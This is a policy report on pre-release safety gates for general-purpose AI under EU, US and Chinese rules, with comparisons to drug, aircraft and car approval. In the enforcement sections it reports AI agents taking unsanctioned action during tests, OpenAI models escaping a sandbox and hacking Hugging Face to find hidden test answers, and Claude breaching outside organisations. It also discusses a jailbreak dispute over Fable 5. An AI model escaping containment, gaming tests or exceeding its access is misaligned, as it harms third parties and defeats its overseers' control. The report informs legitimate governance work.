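# Safety tests before release for general-purpose AI: international norms and the rules of the European Union, the United States and China

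## What a release gate is and who could impose one

A release gate is a rule that bars a developer from releasing an AI model until the model has passed a stated test or review. Governments have long had such rules for medicines and aircraft. Whether to have one for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, became a pressing question in 2026, when the US government in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. The think tank Third Way describes the episode in *Check Before Launch*.

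### General-purpose models

The best-known legal definition of a general-purpose AI model is in Article 3(63) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however the developer markets it, and can go into many different downstream systems or applications. This includes models trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from human labels, but such training is not required. The Act's recitals, explanatory notes that come before the articles, are a little more specific. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act* guide points to Recital 98, which treats models trained in this way as general-purpose once they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Recital 99* gives large generative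 models as the typical example.

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The trained network inside a chatbot is a model, and the chatbot is a system. Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Recital 97 adds a narrow exemption for a company's own model in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. These boundaries matter for any gate because a developer can make heavy use of a powerful model before anything that the law would call a release.

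Most safety law regulates products one at a time. A medical regulator examines a diagnostic tool, for example, and a banking supervisor examines a lending tool. When both tools run on the same model, this approach misses capabilities that come from the model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer controls the training data and safety tuning that determine whether a model can produce it, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. Rules for individual products remain necessary because the same answer can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a clinic. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act,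 a company that builds its own model into its own product therefore has duties for both the model and the product.

In practice, the law still focuses mainly on products. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

### The dangers that tests look for

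The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into eight kinds. Four involve malicious use: criminal content such as scams and non-consensual intimate images, manipulation of beliefs, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions: unreliable behaviour, and loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The other two are society-wide effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

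Testing before release suits some of these risks better than others. AI's effect on wages depends on how millions of people and firms use many models, so testing one model in a laboratory can reveal little about that effect. Tests are more informative about harm that one model could make much easier, which is why the discussion of gates centres on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. On hacking, they cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In February 2026, they considered loss of control a more distant risk. Schwab and colleagues report that by July the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers had each published accounts of AI agents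 taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

In the biological case, the tests showed the models to be neither dangerous nor safe, and the companies themselves decided that release with safeguards was good enough. A gate could give that decision to someone other than the companies.

### The five parts of a gate

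A duty to test becomes a release gate only when someone can block the release based on the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than the firm's own, this veto leads the firm to test more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost lies in the testing rather than in the final decision.

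Any proposed gate can be taken apart into five pieces:

- The trigger decides which models the rule covers. California's Senate Bill 53 uses training compute, with a line at 10^26 operations, as Schwab and colleagues note. A 2026 US executive order uses ability instead, through a classified benchmark of cyber skills. Compute is easier to estimate before training starts, but it may sweep in models that are perfectly safe.
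- The evidence is whatever the decider looks at: the developer's own test results, an outside laboratory's, or the regulator's. Access matters as much as authorship, since an outside tester with little time or no view of the safeguards may learn less than the company already knows.
- The pass criterion states what result is good enough. It could be a limit on dangerous ability, or a requirement that safeguards hold up under attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes release criteria for AI agents that vary with their autonomy, the sensitivity of the setting and the range of things they can do.
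- The decider may be the developer, a private assessor, a government agency or a minister.
- The consequence is what follows a failure, or a decision that never comes.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would make evaluation by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, compulsory before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Even a fully staffed CAISI could only delay a release while it tested the model, because it could not block the model whatever the result.

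### From publication to approval

Arrangements lighter than a gate are common, and people often call them all "vetting" or "pre-release review". The table lists the main forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the developer does before release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publishes its safety policy or test results | The developer |
| Notification | Tells an authority that the model exists | The developer |
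| Voluntary early access | Chooses to let a government test the model | The developer |
| Supervised self-assessment | Tests the model and reduces risks, as the law requires | The developer, unless a regulator steps in |
| Filing | Submits an assessment to an authority | The authority, if it can refuse the filing |
| Approval | Submits evidence and waits for permission | The authority |

Many companies already publish their plans for managing risk as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated these plans, called frontier safety frameworks, in 2025. The European Union combines notification with supervised self-assessment. According to the European Commission, providers of models with systemic risk must notify it, evaluate the models, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The United States relies on voluntary early access. *Controlling Advanced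 Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that, under Executive Order 14409, the government asks companies for 30 days of access to new models before they go to other trusted partners, an arrangement that stops short of licensing.

An arrangement is a release gate if someone other than the developer can block a release and enforce that decision, whatever the arrangement is officially called. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American process may have become an approval regime in practice, because the government has evaluated models, the public has had to wait for them, and nobody knows what standard a model has to meet. If that is right, the United States has the effect of a gate without a criterion for passing it. The James Madison Institute, which also opposes government vetting, makes a similar argument about China. It says the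 country's algorithm registry and safety reviews began as a light requirement after launch and became licensing once officials withheld approval until a model satisfied them. Both organisations are arguing against regulation, but they are right to judge a process by how it works in practice.

### Medicines, aircraft and cars

New medicines in the United States face a full release gate. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The applicant must submit full reports of investigations into whether the drug is safe and works, along with its composition and manufacturing methods. The government then has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer a hearing. Because the law requires an approval, the drug stays off the market even if the government misses that deadline.

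That default came slowly. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that in 1937 an American firm checked a liquid version of a common strep drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The liquid contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover it. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well.

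Carpenter and Ezell list what makes the release gate for drugs workable. A molecule is a definite thing to regulate, the firms are known, trials are hard to hide, and specialists know most of what can go wrong and can estimate how often. Frontier AI fits less well on each count. It is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, many parties build and adapt it, and some of the feared harms have no track record for estimating their probability. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other rules could remove some of these obstacles, and they do not rule out a gate.

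Aircraft may be the closer comparison, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to deal with designs that its existing rules were not written for. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases. Early on, the agency fixes a "certification basis", the set of rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions for new features. The manufacturer proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show compliance with each rule, and the FAA reviews the plan. Prototypes then undergo inspection and flight tests. If the design passes, the FAA approves it by issuing a type certificate. A separate production certificate covers the factory. A type certificate is a necessary step towards selling aircraft to the public, as Paul Cianciolo wrote in *FAA Safety Briefing*, so this too is a gate. The process is attractive for AI because the agency can write the pass criterion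 for an individual design and still settle it before the decisive tests. *Certified Safe* models its AI proposal on this process but starts earlier, with permission to train, because a model can be stolen before it is released.

US car regulation, by contrast, is supervised self-assessment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that cars need no type approval. The manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. The agency encourages manufacturers to run the tests in those standards but leaves it to them to exercise "reasonable care". NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* explains that the compliance office later buys new vehicles from dealers and has contractors test them. A failure can lead to an investigation and, if necessary, an order to recall the vehicles at the manufacturer's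 expense. The standards are binding and backed by penalties, but manufacturers do not have to satisfy an outside body before the first sale.

The car system depends on being able to fix the product after sale. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly change the safeguards or switch the model off. It cannot do this with open weights, where anyone can download the model's parameters, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall such a model after release. The case for a check before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for those that developers run on their own servers.

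### Treaties, statutes, standards and soft law

Anyone who controls access to a model can withhold it. Anthropic, for example, gave its model Mythos to selected partners instead of the public. But a company can reverse its own policy, so the debate about release gates is mostly about binding rules imposed from outside the company.

A legislature can impose a release gate directly by passing a statute that forbids release without approval, names the agency that decides and sets penalties. An EU regulation such as the AI Act has a similar effect across the member states. A government without such a statute has fewer legal options. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the Defense Production Act and two other laws that a US president might invoke, and concluded that none gives a secure basis for compulsory vetting. A country with no frontier developer can still set conditions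 for its own market, but it has to govern foreign companies that it cannot license at home.

Treaties bind states, so a treaty-based gate would normally require each member to pass or apply domestic law to regulate developers. It would not bind states that stayed out. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an AI treaty, but it does not create a release gate.

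A technical standard describes how to do something, such as measure a risk or manage a testing programme. Examples include ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, as laws often do. The US safety rule on car windows, for example, requires manufacturers to meet an industry standard for safety glass. An AI release gate would probably also need technical bodies to write the test methods and a statute to make them compulsory.

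Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without being legally bound by them, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. It can spread a practice quickly, but a signatory that ignores it faces embarrassment rather than a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in their twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body they examined lacked the power to act on its findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

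Third Way wants a mandatory national gate that would keep models that fail from the public. Ball and Frazier prefer a short voluntary testing period, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) rejects pre-approval. The EU's supervised self-assessment and China's filing system are alternatives already in use, and some proposals would have countries set a common gate by treaty.

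## The European Union: developers assess risk and a regulator can intervene

Under the EU's supervised self-assessment, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without prior approval, but the law gives developers of the most advanced models extra safety duties. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office, which gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer, order changes to a model or require the developer to withdraw it.

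### From training to release

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This rule remains in Article 2 of the law as amended in July, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The basic duties are to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

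Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Systemic risk is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The Commission may also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a developer may argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

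Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies budget computing power before a large training run, so this duty can arise months before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes it as a duty to notify once a provider knows that it is developing such a model.

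Article 55 then requires the developer to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The developer can then release the model. None of these steps requires a reply from the Commission, and notifying it does not start a waiting period. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

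### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or what results are good enough. Much of that detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers only models with systemic risk. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

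The chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, they work out how the harm might happen, test the model for the relevant abilities, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

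They then compare the estimate with acceptance criteria that they set in advance. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, these criteria are measurable risk tiers. For example, a company might set one tier at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also allow a safety margin for test errors. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it has committed not to go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

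The Code therefore contains a rule against releasing a model that fails, but the developer writes the pass criterion and decides whether the model meets it. Two companies could set their tiers at different levels for the same danger and both follow the Code. The AI Office receives each company's framework and can object to criteria it finds inadequate, but it has no common limit to apply.

The developer sets out its evidence in a model report, which describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model is released. A signatory to the Code of Practice acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report with its main reasons for going ahead, so a model can be in public use for three weeks before the Office sees the full evidence.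 *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, summarises the rule more strictly, as a report to the Office before the model goes on the market.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This exception is reasonable for a smaller version of an existing product, but should be hard to claim for a model more capable than any before it. The second applies when the company has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. How often companies can use the second exception depends on how many qualified evaluators there are. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the supply as thin.

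After release, the time allowed for a developer's first incident report depends on the harm. It starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

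The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

### The Commission's powers

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 outside specialists, can prompt such an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert.

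In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could watch the tests and adjust its model or its arguments to suit them. When the Commission picks an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months.

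Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

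Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The 3% ceiling also applies to companies that withhold information or access. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

Article 5(3) of the July regulation allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including preventing a model from reaching the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

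This power is the closest the EU's rules for models come to a release gate. Developers can still release a model by default, unless the Commission notices a problem and shows a likely infringement in time. A developer might also challenge the power in court, because it appears in a regulation about procedure and not in the Act itself.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Its most discussed change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the compute threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or the fines in Article 101.

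It did give the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include a company's chatbot running on its own model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can carry out on-site inspections for all these systems, a power that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. If the Act requires an outside body to assess a high-risk system before sale and the system falls under the Office, the Commission is now responsible for that assessment. The EU therefore requires approval before sale for some AI products, but not for the models they run on.

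Another amendment removed the Commission's option to approve the Code of Practice through a formal legal act. The legislators explained that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that signatories comply with the law. The Omnibus also states that the AI Office shall have adequate resources, but the amount still depends on the EU's ordinary budget process.

### The first months of enforcement

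The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

By then the Office already had two difficult cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, the models used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking.

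Anthropic then reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, adds that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The cases involved six runs, the earliest from April. If that account is right, Anthropic took about three months to notice the first.

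Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. Five days earlier, the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

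According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission used its mildest formal power and announced no fine or restriction on a model.

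### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

In both cases the models did their damage during tests, which raises the wider question of whether the AI Act covers such damage. The Act regulates products on a market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews in October doubted that the Act covers the two incidents for this reason.

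But there are good arguments that a developer's duties begin before release. Under Article 55, a developer must assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of its model, and the word "development" would mean little if duties began only at release. The duty to notify can also apply during training. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

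Another argument, which looks weaker than the one from Article 55, is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this limit and notes that the line between laboratory work and real-world testing is often blurred. An agent inside another company's servers is in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and neither developer planned for its model to get out.

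Much depends on the status of the particular model:

- If it was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exclusion for activity before market entry does not fit, and the Commission has a fairly strong case.
- If the developer was preparing it for release, the Commission can wait until the model is on the market and then treat the escape as evidence that the risk assessment was poor. It is much less clear that the Commission could intervene during the tests.
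- If the developer never meant to sell it, the Commission's position is weakest. Recital 97 points towards covering models with systemic risk even in internal use, but recitals only help to interpret the articles and cannot override them.

A model that stays inside a company may therefore fall outside the Act even if it can break into other people's systems. Requiring approval before release would leave the same gap, because a model can do such harm before its developer asks to release it.

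### Can self-assessment be enforced?

The case for the EU's approach is that the people who know a model best assess its risks, under threat of serious penalties. A developer can release a model on the day it finishes its assessment. The regulator can focus on the companies or risks that worry it most instead of examining every model. It can also review a model months after release, when users have found problems that the tests missed.

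The Commission expects to do most of this by talking with developers. Its officials describe technical compliance dialogues, in which they go through a developer's methods and ask for improvements, as their "first tool of choice", and would use formal powers if the dialogues fail. Christoph adds that having one central enforcer avoids a weakness of EU privacy law, which authorities in 27 countries apply unevenly. He also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of the law taking effect. None of the early cases brought a fine in the first year, but he thinks platforms still took their duties more seriously.

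This requires a regulator that can tell a sound risk assessment from one that is merely well written. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, and just over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has since given the Office more to do.

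In a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission. The Office can draw on the Scientific Panel too, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. These additions help, but most panel members have full-time jobs elsewhere. Forty people may be enough to investigate two companies, but they could hardly repeat the main tests on every new frontier model, so the Office has to trust most of what developers report.

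A small staff would be an even bigger problem for an approval system, because every model would have to wait for an official to look at it. The shortage is therefore a better argument for giving the AI Office more people than for replacing self-assessment. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for roughly this in an open letter that Uuk describes. They noted that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market.

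Another difficulty is that companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did. The Commission says the law binds them anyway. In its guidelines, it promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail, which gives companies some reason to sign. Those that don't sign also take up more of the AI Office's time, because they can propose their own reporting schedules and arrangements for outside testing, and officials then have to judge whether these satisfy Article 55.

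## The United States: voluntary tests, an export ban and state laws

No U.S. federal law requires developers to test a general-purpose model before releasing it. Federal testers work by agreement with the companies. In June 2026, however, the government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and then persuaded OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Three states have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

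### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does much of the federal testing before release. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. At that time, an executive order required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 but kept the institute under a new name.

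In May 2026, CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers can hand over models with reduced safeguards, so that testers see what a model can do without refusals and filters. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements also allow tests after release, and CAISI has renegotiated its older deals with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities.

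The agreements give CAISI access to models but no power over their release. The centre is also short of money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts its operating budget at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

The public may learn little from the tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results. According to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026), the national cyber director told CAISI in June to stop releasing reports on advanced models.

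### Mythos and the June executive order

The administration's attitude to testing shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could repair their systems first. Officials then spent weeks arguing over how strict a federal testing programme should be. An early version reportedly included 90 days of access, which fell to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

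Trump signed the result on 2 June. The text, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

- The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered.
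- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

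The order does not specify what should happen if a model does badly. This omission makes more sense if the purpose is to give defenders a head start. Other parts of the order direct agencies to strengthen federal networks and create a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. Defenders need time for that work whether or not the model has passed a test.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers only that section, so it does not guarantee that developers will never need permission. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws and states that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. A developer could not rely on the order to resist a restriction under another law.

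The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part in the process, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make the model subject to review.

### The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

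On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence from his department to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

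The likely legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the ban was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

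He considers the legal framework plausible but doubts that it extends this far. The rules fit a model's weights well, but the weights of a model like Fable stay on the developer's servers. Customers abroad receive only the answers, and American export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such access, which suggests its members saw a gap. The department withdrew the letter in less than three weeks, leaving the question unresolved.

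The government's reasons came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards, which is called a jailbreak. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export ban as a last resort.

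Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every frontier release. Anthropic also said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

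Both sides accepted that someone had found a jailbreak, but they disagreed about how serious it was and had no agreed standard for judging it. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls. The government had taken part in testing the model before release, but this gave Anthropic no assurance that it could keep the model on sale.

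Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official gave another reason. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. This is the same head-start reasoning as in the executive order. It supports a short delay better than it supports treating Anthropic's model as uniquely dangerous, since it would apply equally to any model with similar abilities.

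The ban also harmed security. Allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. In early June, Anthropic had offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the directive "baffling". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he could not reconcile it with the administration's willingness to loosen controls on chip sales to China.

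The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American companies and agencies that a letter from Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks and address them. Lutnick said that the department had re-evaluated the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands, but he did not publish any test that they had passed.

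### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

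The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest version of the model, says such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

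OpenAI supported its case for release with its own tests, in which Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. It therefore judged Sol to be below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. It also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

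The broad launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not specify the changes in those remarks, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review improved the model's safety.

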